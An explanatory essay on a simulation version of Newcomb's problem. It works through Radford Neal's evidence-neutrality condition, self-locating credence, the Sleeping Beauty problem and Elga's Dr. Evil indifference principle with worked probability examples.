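# Evidence-neutrality in decision theory: does your choice tell you whether you are the real or the simulated participant?

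## Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates you

In one version of Newcomb's problem, a long-standing puzzle about rational choice, a predictor forecasts your decision by running a detailed simulation of your thoughts. While you deliberate, you may be the real participant, who goes home with the money, or the simulated one, whose decision serves as the forecast. Evidence-neutrality holds if the probability that you are the real participant is the same whichever option you learn you have taken. The statistician Radford Neal relies on this condition in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) to work out what you should do, though he does not name it.

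William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the original problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A predictor examines you and then shows you two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or take both, and you keep whatever is inside. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. The predictor made its prediction and set the contents before you began to deliberate, and nobody can change them now.

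The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that the prediction matches your choice, given that choice. Neal assumes that R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. He also requires that nothing you know about yourself changes R. Without that requirement, you could argue that R doesn't apply to you, because a predictor who is right about 90% of people might be wrong about the 10% who are unusual, and you might think you are one of them.

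### Why the two decision theories disagree

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should take the option with the highest expected value conditional on your taking it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should take the option whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The two rules can give different answers when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is good evidence that it is full, but does not cause it to be full.

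Suppose for now that you know you are the real participant, perhaps because the predictor only gave you a questionnaire. Under EDT you weigh the possible contents of the opaque box by their probability given your act, and the two options come out at:

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R = 0.9, the expected value of taking one box is $900,000, and that of taking both is $101,000. The two are equal at R = 0.5005, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box whenever R is higher than that, which is only slightly better than chance. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001.

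Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect which option you should choose. Let s be your credence, or degree of belief, that the opaque box is full. Your act cannot alter the contents, so s is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth s × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth s × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of s, so decision theorists say that it dominates.

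The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrate this argument with an imaginary friend who helped to prepare the boxes and knows what is in them. She would advise you to take both whether the opaque box was empty or full, so you hardly need to wait for her advice. One-boxers answer that people who reason like this almost always leave with $1,000, while those who take one box almost always leave with $1,000,000. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years. Lewis favored taking both boxes however reliable the predictor was, and Neal does too as long as the predictor works from general facts about people like you.

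### A predictor who copies your thinking

Neal changes his answer when the predictor becomes nearly perfect, because he argues that such accuracy requires reproducing the person's thinking. A predictor could achieve moderate accuracy by grouping people by traits such as education and blood pressure, recording what each group has chosen in the past, and forecasting accordingly. Neal argues that this method cannot reach an accuracy of 0.9999, because some people's choices depend on small accidents of thought, such as whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation.

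In this version of the problem, the predictor measures your brain and body in great detail while you sit in an examination room. A computer then simulates you and the room where you will choose, running your deliberation faster than real time until the simulated you reaches a decision. The predictor fills the opaque box if the simulated you chose one box and leaves it empty if the simulated you chose two. The predictor only then lets you into the real room to start deliberating.

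Nobody can do anything close to this at present, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy because a quantum state can't be duplicated without disturbing it. Neal guesses that a close likeness is possible in principle, though for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. For the sake of argument, he assumes that R is only slightly less than one. The small difference from one matters because it allows the real and simulated participants to choose differently.

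Two participants, one real and one simulated, now face what looks to each like the same question, but their acts have different effects. The real participant's act determines whether they get the extra $1,000, while the simulated participant's act determines whether the opaque box contains $1 million.

Lewis came close to this in 1979. He called simulation the predictive process "par excellence", and described making a replica of himself, placing it in a replica of his predicament and watching whether it took the thousand. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and other writers could describe the replica without asking which of the two they were. In Lewis's defence, he wanted to show that the prisoner's dilemma is really a pair of Newcomb problems, with each prisoner acting as a rough replica of the other. In that dilemma, two separated prisoners each gain by betraying the other, although both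 do better if neither does. Since the threshold for predictive accuracy is only 0.5005, very rough replicas will do, and Lewis included scale models and beads on an abacus. The question doesn't arise for the prisoners, because each knows which one he is. But Lewis also included a flesh-and-blood duplicate copied atom for atom, and in that case it is hard to avoid asking whether you are the original or the duplicate.

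The people who did ask this question seem to have thought of it independently. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) recalls writing a paper on the idea some twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. By the time he returned to it, two bloggers had published the same idea, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in November 2005 and someone writing as "Count Iblis" that December.

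Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* starts from the claim that predicting your choice of boxes is "you-complete", meaning as hard as predicting anything else about you. You might decide by counting the letters in a half-forgotten phrase from summer camp. A predictor that reliably foresees this must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a copy of you. You then can't tell whether you are the original, even by pinching yourself, because the copy does the same.

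One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor only has to get the boxes right, and that copying a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling you liked. Another reader doubted that real people, with their limited powers of thought, can do so. Aaronson's reply seems to work only for some choosers. Someone who always takes one box out of habit can be predicted without a copy, and Neal's argument requires only that some participants can't be predicted without one.

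Aaronson took up the argument again in a 2013 book, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, list several later versions. They also suggest, more boldly, that even if the predictor runs no literal simulation, perhaps you should count the prediction as a possible you, because it matches your behaviour just as an exact copy would.

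### The four states and their payoffs

Neal's notation keeps apart two kinds of fact that are easy to run together:

- W: you are the real participant. Not-W: you are the simulated one.
- A₁, A₂: the real participant takes one box, or two.
- S₁, S₂: the simulated participant takes one box, or two. This is also the prediction.
- D₁, D₂: you take one box, or two, whichever participant you are.
- O₁, O₂: the other participant takes one box, or two.

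An outside observer could record the real participant's choice, A, and the simulated participant's choice, S, without knowing which participant you are. W, D and O each refer to you. If W is true, you are the real participant, so your choice D is A and the other participant's choice O is S. If W is false, D is S and O is A.

While you deliberate, the world is in one of four states, depending on which participant you are and what the other one does. The payoffs below, from Neal, are what the real participant receives.

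| | You are real, the simulation takes one (W & S₁) | You are real, the simulation takes two (W & S₂) | You are simulated, the real participant takes one (not-W & A₁) | You are simulated, the real participant takes two (not-W & A₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one (D₁) | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take two (D₂) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

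If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If you are simulated, taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000 whatever he or she then does. Neither option dominates, so a causal decision theorist has to ask how probable W is, and will take one box unless nearly certain of being real. The imaginary friend is also less help than before. As Neal pointed out in 2006, the predictor may have simulated you without her, and if she does exist and understands the situation, she will tell you to take one box.

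This table depends on two assumptions. The first is that a good simulation is conscious and cannot tell that it is a simulation. Neal bases this on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, which he assumes without argument. Someone who thinks the simulation would be a mindless "zombie" can infer from being conscious that they are the real participant, which returns them to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. There are also other objections to the claim that you cannot tell whether you are the simulation.

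The second assumption is that the simulated participant cares how much money the real participant gets. The simulation will probably stop running soon after it decides, and it will never spend any of the money. Neal still thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care, since its thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's and it can never be sure that it isn't that person. Aaronson stipulates that even if you are simulated, you are trying to maximise what the real you earns. In 2006 Neal mentioned that a tidier way to secure the assumption is to suppose you meant to give the money to charity all along. A simulation that cared only about itself would have to interpret the right-hand half of the table differently.

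### Self-locating credence

W is an unusual thing to assign a probability to, because you could know everything about what the world contains, including that there are two participants and what each chose, and still not know which one you are. Your probability for W is a self-locating credence, a degree of belief about who or where you are in the world rather than what the world is like. Philosophers disagree about how to form such credences, and their standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga described in 2000.

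Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they leave her asleep until the experiment ends on Wednesday. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but on waking she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

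One answer, which Lewis defended in 2001, is that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. She was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. The corresponding rule, halfing, keeps each world's prior probability and divides it evenly among your possible positions in that world. It gives 1/2 to Monday with heads, 1/4 to Monday with tails and 1/4 to Tuesday with tails.

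Elga's answer is 1/3. If the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Thirding weights each world by how many positions in it could be yours, which here gives each of the three possible wakings a probability of 1/3.

Neal finds the case for a credence of a third in heads conclusive, partly because of a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she may accept a bet that wins her $2 if the coin landed tails and loses her $3 if it landed heads. If her credence in heads is a half, she expects to lose 50 cents and declines. If it is a third, she expects to gain about 33 cents and accepts. Over many repetitions, accepting is profitable because tails brings two wins, worth $4 in total, while heads brings one loss of $3. A halfer can reply that Beauty makes the bet twice on tails, which raises the stakes without necessarily making tails more likely.

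The same dispute can arise with a predictor. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, the predictor simulates you and bases that decision on the simulation's choice. These predictions are right 75% of the time. You might be in any of three positions: the real participant after heads, the real participant after tails, or the simulated participant after tails. Halfing gives you a credence of 1/4 in being simulated, and thirding gives 1/3.

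In Neal's main case, the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, so every possible world contains two positions that could be yours. Halfing and thirding therefore give the same credence in W, 1/2, before you take account of your choice.

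## What it means for a choice to say nothing about which participant you are

Evidence-neutrality compares three of your credences in W, the event that you are the real participant. You can ask how probable W is if you take one box (D₁), how probable it is if you take two (D₂), and how probable it is when you suppose neither. The condition holds if all three answers are the same:

Pr(W given D₁) = Pr(W given D₂) = Pr(W)

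Neal writes this with a number filled in. He uses B for everything else you know that might bear on the matter, such as where you live, whether you have a headache and which way you first felt inclined to choose. With a vertical bar for "given", his equations 45 to 47 are:

- Pr(W | B) = Pr(not-W | B) = 1/2
- Pr(W | D₁ & B) = Pr(not-W | D₁ & B) = 1/2
- Pr(W | D₂ & B) = Pr(not-W | D₂ & B) = 1/2

These probabilities are your own degrees of belief, which Neal distinguishes from the frequencies an outside observer could record. He assumes the first equation as part of the scenario and derives the other two from the claim that your decision "should also not be informative about whether you are the real Participant". The label "evidence-neutrality" is unrelated to Timothy Williamson's "Evidence Neutrality", which concerns whether inquirers can always agree on what counts as evidence. Weatherson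 (2009) discusses Williamson's idea in *Evidence Neutrality*.

The figure of 1/2 is an extra assumption. Evidence-neutrality would also hold if all three credences were 1/4, or 0.9. It holds trivially in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where you are certain of being real and remain certain whatever you do.

Your overall credence in W is the average of the credences you would have after taking one box and after taking two, weighted by how probable you think each option is. If those two credences are equal, your overall credence equals them too. If taking one box would make you more confident of being real, taking two must make you less confident. This assumes that you give each option a nonzero probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the probability of H given E as Pr(H & E) divided by Pr(E), so if you were certain you would take one box, Pr(W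 given D₂) would be undefined.

### The same condition in terms of how each participant chooses

It is hard to judge directly whether a choice is evidence about who you are. Bayes' theorem turns this into a question about how the two participants behave:

Pr(W given D₁) = Pr(W) × Pr(D₁ given W) / Pr(D₁)

The left side equals Pr(W) only if the fraction on the right equals one, which means that Pr(D₁ given W) = Pr(D₁). Since Pr(D₁) is itself an average of Pr(D₁ given W) and Pr(D₁ given not-W), evidence-neutrality holds exactly when

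Pr(D₁ given W) = Pr(D₁ given not-W)

In other words, you must be as likely to take one box if you are real as if you are simulated. (This form assumes that you are not already certain which one you are.)

When the two probabilities differ, the odds version of the theorem gives how far your credence moves. Your odds of being real, given that you take one box, are your prior odds multiplied by Pr(D₁ given W) / Pr(D₁ given not-W). Suppose you start at even odds and would take one box with probability 60% if real and 50% if simulated. Taking one box then moves the odds to 6 to 5, a credence of 0.545 in being real, and taking two boxes moves them to 4 to 5, a credence of 0.444.

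In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence is "irrelevant" to a hypothesis when it leaves the probability of the hypothesis unchanged. Irrelevance is symmetric, so if your choice is irrelevant to whether you are real, then whether you are real is also irrelevant to what you will choose.

Pr(D₁ given W) is the probability that the real participant takes one box while still as unsure as you are now about which participant they are. It is not the probability that you would take one box if someone told you that you were the real participant. A causal decision theorist told this would take both boxes. A person could therefore be certain to behave differently on learning which participant they are and still satisfy evidence-neutrality, because neither participant learns this before choosing.

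### Why only the mismatches matter

If W is independent of the pair of choices, then learning what the real participant does and what the simulated participant does, without learning which one you are, would not change your credence in being real. Neal's main case has this feature if you divide your credence evenly between the two positions in each possible world.

Given independence, the probability that you take one box if you are real is just Pr(A₁), the probability that the real participant takes one box. The probability that you take one box if you are simulated is Pr(S₁). Each of these has two parts:

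- Pr(A₁) = Pr(A₁ & S₁) + Pr(A₁ & S₂)
- Pr(S₁) = Pr(A₁ & S₁) + Pr(A₂ & S₁)

Both sums include the case where the two participants both take one box, so that case cancels. Evidence-neutrality then holds exactly when

Pr(A₁ & S₂) = Pr(A₂ & S₁)

The real participant must be as likely to take one box while the simulated one takes two as the other way round.

If both participants choose alike, your choice is no evidence about which one you are. If only the simulated participant takes one box, then taking one box means that you are simulated, and taking two means that you are real. If only the real participant takes one box, the reverse is true. You don't know which of these cases you are in, so the evidence cancels out if the two kinds of mismatch are equally probable. Statisticians rely on the same fact when they give two diagnostic tests to the same patients. To find out whether one test gives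 more positive results than the other, they only need to look at the patients on whom the tests disagree.

The equal-mismatch rule can fail without independence. Suppose a predictor runs a second simulation as a check whenever the first one takes two boxes, and the copies are so exact that all the participants choose alike. Then there are no mismatches of either kind. But if you take one box, there are two participants, and your credence in being the real one should be 1/2. If you take two boxes, there are three, and it should be 1/3. Your choice is evidence about whether you are real because it is evidence about how many participants there are.

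### A biased simulation

Suppose the banknotes in the transparent box look slightly less tempting in the simulation than in the real room, so a few people who would take both boxes in the real room take only one in the simulation. Nobody does the reverse. Let the probability be 0.5 that both participants take one box, 0.4 that both take two, 0.1 that only the simulated participant takes one, and 0 that only the real participant does.

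The predictor is right 90% of the time. If you start with a credence of 1/2 in being real, whatever the two participants do, each row of probability divides evenly between your being real and your being simulated:

| What the two participants do | Probability | You are real and take one | You are simulated and take one | You are real and take two | You are simulated and take two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
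| Both take one box | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both take two boxes | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the simulated one takes one box | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the real one takes one box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The probability that you take one box is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, where 0.25 is the probability that you are real and take one box. So Pr(W given D₁) = 0.25/0.55, or about 0.455. Similarly, Pr(W given D₂) = 0.25/0.45, or about 0.556. Taking one box is therefore weak evidence that you are the simulation, and taking two is weak evidence that you are the real participant.

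If you split the same 10% of mismatches into 5% of each kind, the predictor is still right 90% of the time. But now each participant takes one box with probability 0.55, so your credence in being real stays at 1/2 whichever option you take.

With W independent of the choices and a prior credence of 1/2, the amount by which taking one box changes your credence in being real is

[Pr(A₁ & S₂) − Pr(A₂ & S₁)] / [4 × Pr(D₁)]

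For the biased simulation, this is −0.1/2.2, or about −0.045, which matches the fall from 0.5 to 0.455. The numerator depends on how lopsided the errors are and the denominator on how common the choice is, so a given imbalance is more revealing when the choice is rare.

The biased simulation does not meet Neal's requirement of equal accuracy for both choices. The predictor is right about all real participants who take one box but only 80% of those who take two.

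Equal accuracy is not enough to restore neutrality, though. Suppose that 80 out of 100 real participants take one box and 20 take two, and that the predictor predicts 90% of each group correctly. Eight of the one-boxers have a simulation that takes two boxes, while two of the two-boxers have a simulation that takes one, because the same error rate produces more errors in the larger group. In total, 80 real and 74 simulated participants take one box, and 20 real and 26 simulated participants take two. Your credence in being real should therefore be 80/154, or about 0.519, if you take one box, and 20/46, or about 0.435, if you take two.

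Neal also assumes that, with a good simulation, the simulated participant's choice is as good a guide to the real participant's choice as the real one's is to the simulated one's. This requirement excludes both examples. If Pr(S₁ given A₁) equals Pr(A₁ given S₁), and there is some chance that both participants take one box, then Pr(A₁) must equal Pr(S₁), which is the equal-mismatch condition again. In the biased simulation, Pr(S₁ given A₁) is 1, but Pr(A₁ given S₁) is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.833. Whether you are entitled to expect such symmetry depends on the case for evidence-neutrality itself.

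### Conditions that are easy to confuse with it

Evidence-neutrality neither requires nor guarantees equal credence in being real or simulated. Neal's first equation sets those credences equal before you take account of your choice. The biased simulation satisfies that equation but violates the other two. In the example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin and runs a simulation only on tails, so your credence in being simulated is 1/4 if you are a halfer and 1/3 if you are a thirder. Suppose the simulation is an exact copy that always chooses as you do, and the coin toss is independent of what sort of chooser you are. Then you are equally likely to take one box in all three positions (real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails), so learning your choice leaves your credence in being real at 3/4 or 2/3.

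Neal uses uneven odds in another version, where the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. He supposes that you and the simulations all choose at random, each taking one box with the same probability. Your credence in being the real participant is then 1/4, and he uses that figure whatever you choose.

**Uninformative background knowledge.** Neal assumes that B, the rest of what you know, does not help you work out whether you are real. This assumption covers what you know before you choose, and your choice is further information. In the biased simulation, the less tempting banknotes might affect only the last step of your deliberation, and you might know that the predictor's computer reproduces your headache, your memories and your first inclination perfectly. None of these would then help you tell which participant you are, but your choice still would.

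Conversely, evidence-neutrality can hold when Neal's equations are false. Suppose the predictor's scanner misses half of all headaches, so a headache is twice as common among real participants as among simulated ones. If you notice that you have a headache, your credence in being real should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If real and simulated people with headaches are equally likely to take one box, your credence stays at 2/3 whichever option you take. Evidence-neutrality would then hold relative to what you know, but Neal's equations would be false because they all contain the figure 1/2.

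Both conditions differ from Neal's general requirement that nothing you know about yourself should change the predictor's accuracy. That requirement concerns whether the prediction is right, given your choice. It does not cover whether you are the person making the choice or the person whose choice serves as the prediction, so Neal has to add an assumption about W when he discusses simulation.

A predictor can be right 90% of the time without evidence-neutrality, as the biased simulation shows. If W is independent of the choices, a perfect predictor would guarantee evidence-neutrality, because the simulated and real choices would always match. A nearly perfect predictor keeps the shift in your credence that you are real small, as long as both options are reasonably common. With 99.99% overall accuracy and even chances of taking one box or two, your choice can shift that credence by at most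 0.00005.

A choice can reveal which participant you are even if it is rarely made. Suppose that both participants take one box with probability 0.9999, and that in the remaining cases the real participant has a last-minute impulse to take both, which the simulation does not reproduce. The predictor is right 99.99% of the time, but if you take both boxes you can be certain that you are real. This predictor is always wrong about people who take both boxes, so it fails Neal's test of accuracy, which he applies to each choice separately. It would pass a test of overall accuracy, which Neal notes is how the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the requirement in 1975.

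Evidence-neutrality does not require a highly accurate predictor either. Neal imagines a predictor whose simulation is excellent but whose careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. If the simulated participant always chooses as the real one does, and the assistant makes a mistake 30% of the time, the predictor's accuracy is only 0.7. Your choice still gives you no evidence about which participant you are, since the assistant's mistakes come after the simulated participant has decided. In this variant the prediction can differ from the simulated participant's choice, and only the latter matters for W.

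Nothing you do while deliberating can change whether you are real or simulated, but your choice can still be evidence about which you are. Ordering dinner in fluent French, for example, is evidence that you grew up in France, though it has no effect on where you grew up. In the biased simulation, taking both boxes raises your credence that you are real from 0.5 to about 0.556. The same distinction between causing something and being evidence for it divides causal and evidential decision theorists over the opaque box.

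The two theories therefore use different credences in W. Under EDT, you evaluate D₁ using Pr(W given D₁) and D₂ using Pr(W given D₂). Under CDT, you use Pr(W) for both. In a 1981 passage that Neal quotes, Lewis insisted that causal decision theorists must use unconditional credences about how outcomes depend on their acts. A causal decision theorist who faced the biased simulation and had no idea yet what they would do would use 0.5 for both options, even while agreeing that the choice would be evidence about who they were.

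## The case for treating the choice as uninformative, and the objections

Neal gives no separate argument for his claim that your decision should be uninformative about whether you are the real participant. He comes closest to one later in the same calculation, where he remarks that with a good simulation all probabilities should be the same whether you suppose you are real or simulated. Spelled out, the argument seems to need three premises:

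1. Same evidence: while they deliberate, the real and simulated participants have the same evidence.
2. Equal credence: if two people in the same possible world have the same evidence, each should think it equally likely that they are either one.
3. Same process: the two participants choose in the same way, so you are as likely to take one box if you are real as if you are simulated.

Let p be the probability that you take one box, in either position. Same evidence and equal credence together give Pr(W) = 1/2, and Bayes' theorem then gives:

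Pr(W given D₁) = (1/2 × p) / (1/2 × p + 1/2 × p) = 1/2

Replacing p with 1 − p gives the same answer for taking two boxes, as long as p is neither zero nor one.

Evidence-neutrality follows from the same-process assumption, while the equal-credence assumption only sets the starting credence at 1/2. If you start with any other credence w, p still cancels and you end up at w. An objection to equal credence therefore challenges Neal's figure of 1/2 but not evidence-neutrality.

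Applying equal credence again after you have chosen doesn't remove the need for the same-process assumption. You still can't tell who you are, but you now know that you took one box, which may be true of only one participant. In a world where only the simulated participant takes one box, you must be the simulation. Equal credence still gives 1/2 in worlds where both take one box, but it doesn't determine how probable the other worlds are.

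"Same process" also assumes that what the two participants choose has no bearing on which of them you are. Equal credence guarantees this, but so would a fixed credence of 0.9 in every possible world.

### Do the two participants have the same evidence?

The premise that the real and simulated participants have the same evidence fails if the simulation would not be conscious, since being conscious would then show that you are real. Neal replies in a footnote that such a simulation is just another forecasting method, and that you should treat its forecast like one based on statistics about people like you. In that case, he would take both boxes. He declines to argue for this, but under CDT the only reason to take one box was that you might be the simulation.

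Suppose you have a credence of 1/2 that the simulation would be conscious. There are then either one or two positions you could be in, as with the predictor who simulates you only if a coin lands tails, so halfers and thirders will again disagree about how likely you are to be simulated. On either view, your choice doesn't change your credence that you are simulated, provided that you would choose the same way in every position and that your choice is no evidence about whether simulations are conscious.

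There may also be no fact of the matter about whether a simulation could be you. The forum post *Naturalized induction* suggests that no statement about which algorithm a physical process carries out is objectively true or false, and gives an example in which a decision depends on such a statement. Two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Agent 1's button creates 1 unit of value and agent 2's destroys 50. You know that you could be agent 1. If you could equally well be agent 2, pressing has an expected value of −24.5 under CDT, so you shouldn't press. If agent 2 doesn't count as a possible you, then under CDT you should press.

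According to the same post, matching behaviour is not a reliable way to settle the question. Two sorting programs can give the same output for every list while working in quite different ways. This counts against the suggestion by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer that you could be any prediction that matches your behaviour.

Neal raises a related puzzle about AI participants running on ordinary digital computers. If two computers run identical programs in identical artificial environments, he isn't sure whether there are two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, there are no longer two positions to divide your credence between.

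Even a conscious simulation might contain clues that it is a simulation. Neal assumes that nothing you know before choosing bears on whether you are real. But in 2006 Neal argued that in puzzles of this kind you should take account of everything you know, including all your memories, because it is unclear what is relevant. The two participants are bound to differ in some of their passing thoughts, since the simulation is imperfect and small differences can grow. Weatherson (2005) raises this problem in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* for a man who wakes up unsure whether he is himself or a duplicate. He sees certain colours, feels certain pains and has certain fleeting thoughts. He doesn't know that these are independent of who he is, so he can't rule out that they are evidence.

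Strictly, then, the premise that the participants have the same evidence is false once their thoughts diverge. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that your evidence is equally probable in either position. Suppose that the two participants begin deliberating in indistinguishable states, and that a certain childhood memory surfaces in 3% of real deliberations and 3% of simulated ones. If it surfaces in yours, you learn nothing about whether you are real, even though the other participant probably isn't having the same thought. If the figures were 3% and 2%, your credence that you are real would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Weatherson worries that you have no way of knowing that the two percentages are equal.

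Some philosophers would reject the premise for a different reason. On Timothy Williamson's view, as Weatherson describes it, your evidence depends on what you know and not only on how things seem to you. The real participant knows that they have hands, but the simulated participant has none and so cannot know this, however vivid the impression. The real participant would then have evidence that they are real, and could be confident of it. Weatherson doesn't consider this a devastating objection, because someone who defends equal credence can reject Williamson's view. The objection is also of little help to someone facing the boxes, since the simulated participant will be just as ready to claim this evidence and neither can check which of them is right.

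### Dr. Evil and the indifference principle

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends equal credence with a story. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, whose messages are never false, sends him a message saying that it has built a replica of the battlestation and put a duplicate of Dr. Evil inside. The duplicate always has the same experiences as Dr. Evil, so the duplicate is reading this message too. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. If he doesn't, it will torture him.

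Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate, and he should think both equally likely. His plans are not worth that much risk of torture.

The general principle concerns centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world together with a particular person and time in it, so it specifies both what the world is like and where you are in it. Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers are in states that feel exactly the same. His indifference principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. The principle doesn't require you to take seriously the idea that you are a brain in a vat and nothing else exists, because that would be a different possible world. It does apply to positions at different times, which matters for Neal's scenario because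 the simulated participant has finished deliberating before the real one starts.

Elga's argument concerns a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and the two wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga adds a coin toss that has no effect on the duplication and has a 10% chance of landing heads. He makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

- The probability of heads is 10%.
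- If Al supposes that he is Al, the probability of heads is still 10%.
- If he supposes that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the probability of heads is again 10%.

The last two claims imply that "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as probable as "heads and Al". Since tails has a probability of 90%, the two tails cases get 45% each. "Heads and Al" then gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence in being Al is therefore 45% + 5%, or 50%.

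The claim about the mixed supposition is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variant in which only one person wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma; if it lands tails, they wake the duplicate and put Al in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that waking tells this person nothing about the coin, because someone was going to wake up feeling exactly as he does whichever way it landed, and that his credence in heads should therefore stay at 10%.

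The person who wakes can't infer from his memory of being Al that the coin landed heads, because the duplicate has the same memories. Elga points out that whoever wakes would announce with relief that he had made it, however the coin had landed. Similarly, remembering your walk from the examination room to the boxes doesn't show that you are the real participant, because the simulated one remembers it too.

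Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. Suppose Al, in the version where both people wake, would be 90% confident of being Al. If he then learns that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, he should give heads a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 and tails a weight of 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began with equal credence in being Al and being the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga replied by email that he could treat the controversial claim as a premise that is plausible in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would avoid the circularity, but they don't find the premise plausible without assuming indifference. They still think indifference is a reasonable default when you have no reason to favour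 either position. That may be enough for Neal, who needs only a sensible starting credence, not a proof that every other one is irrational.

### Weatherson's criticism

Weatherson mainly objects that the indifference principle treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of a probability. He borrows a distinction from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes between what Knight called risk and uncertainty. A fair roulette wheel involves risk, because you don't know where the ball will land but have good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is a case of uncertainty, since you have no good reason to choose any precise number. Weatherson thinks that not knowing who you are is also a case of uncertainty.

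He would represent your opinion with a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8. If the two positions are symmetrical, you should have the same range for each, but you don't have to narrow it to 1/2. He uses a horse race to show how this undermines Elga's coma case. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. At first she can give probability 1/6 to the die having landed on two. She then hears Mack celebrating a win, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Her opinion about the die may become as vague as her opinion about the horses. Similarly, the person who wakes up in the coma case knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no definite probability for being Al, he may no longer have one for heads.

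A defender of indifference can point out that if the predictor runs one simulation for each real participant, half of the deliberations are real, so anyone who always guesses "I am real" will be right half the time. This case looks more like the roulette wheel than the nuclear attack. Weatherson could answer that someone spins the wheel, whereas nobody picked you at random from the deliberations. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further than Weatherson and argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling. On her view, such credences in practice only express our goals, and indifference is not a basic principle of rationality.

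Evidence-neutrality can hold even when your credence in being real is a range. Suppose the range is 0.2 to 0.8 and, for every probability in it, you are equally likely to take one box whether you are real or simulated. Weatherson's rule for learning is to update each probability separately. Your choice changes none of them, so your credence still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 afterward. The range also makes little practical difference in Neal's scenario, where a causal decision theorist should take one box even with a credence of 0.8 in being real.

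### More than one simulation

If the predictor runs n simulations and you cannot tell any of the n + 1 participants apart, indifference gives you a credence of 1/(n + 1) in being real. If each participant takes one box with probability p, then

Pr(W given D₁) = [p/(n + 1)] / p = 1/(n + 1)

and the same holds for taking two boxes. With three simulations the credence is 1/4, the figure Neal uses. With 999 it is only 0.001, but your choice still doesn't affect it, as long as the number of simulations doesn't depend on what anyone chooses.

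If the real participant takes one box with probability 50% and each of three simulations does so with probability 60%, neutrality fails. Your credence in being real falls from 0.25 to about 0.217 if you take one box, and rises to about 0.294 if you take two.

Elga is uneasy about how easily the number of duplicates can affect these credences. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each with experiences like his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. On receiving the message, he should then be confident that he is one of these brains, and so refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga doesn't like the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race", but he keeps the principle.

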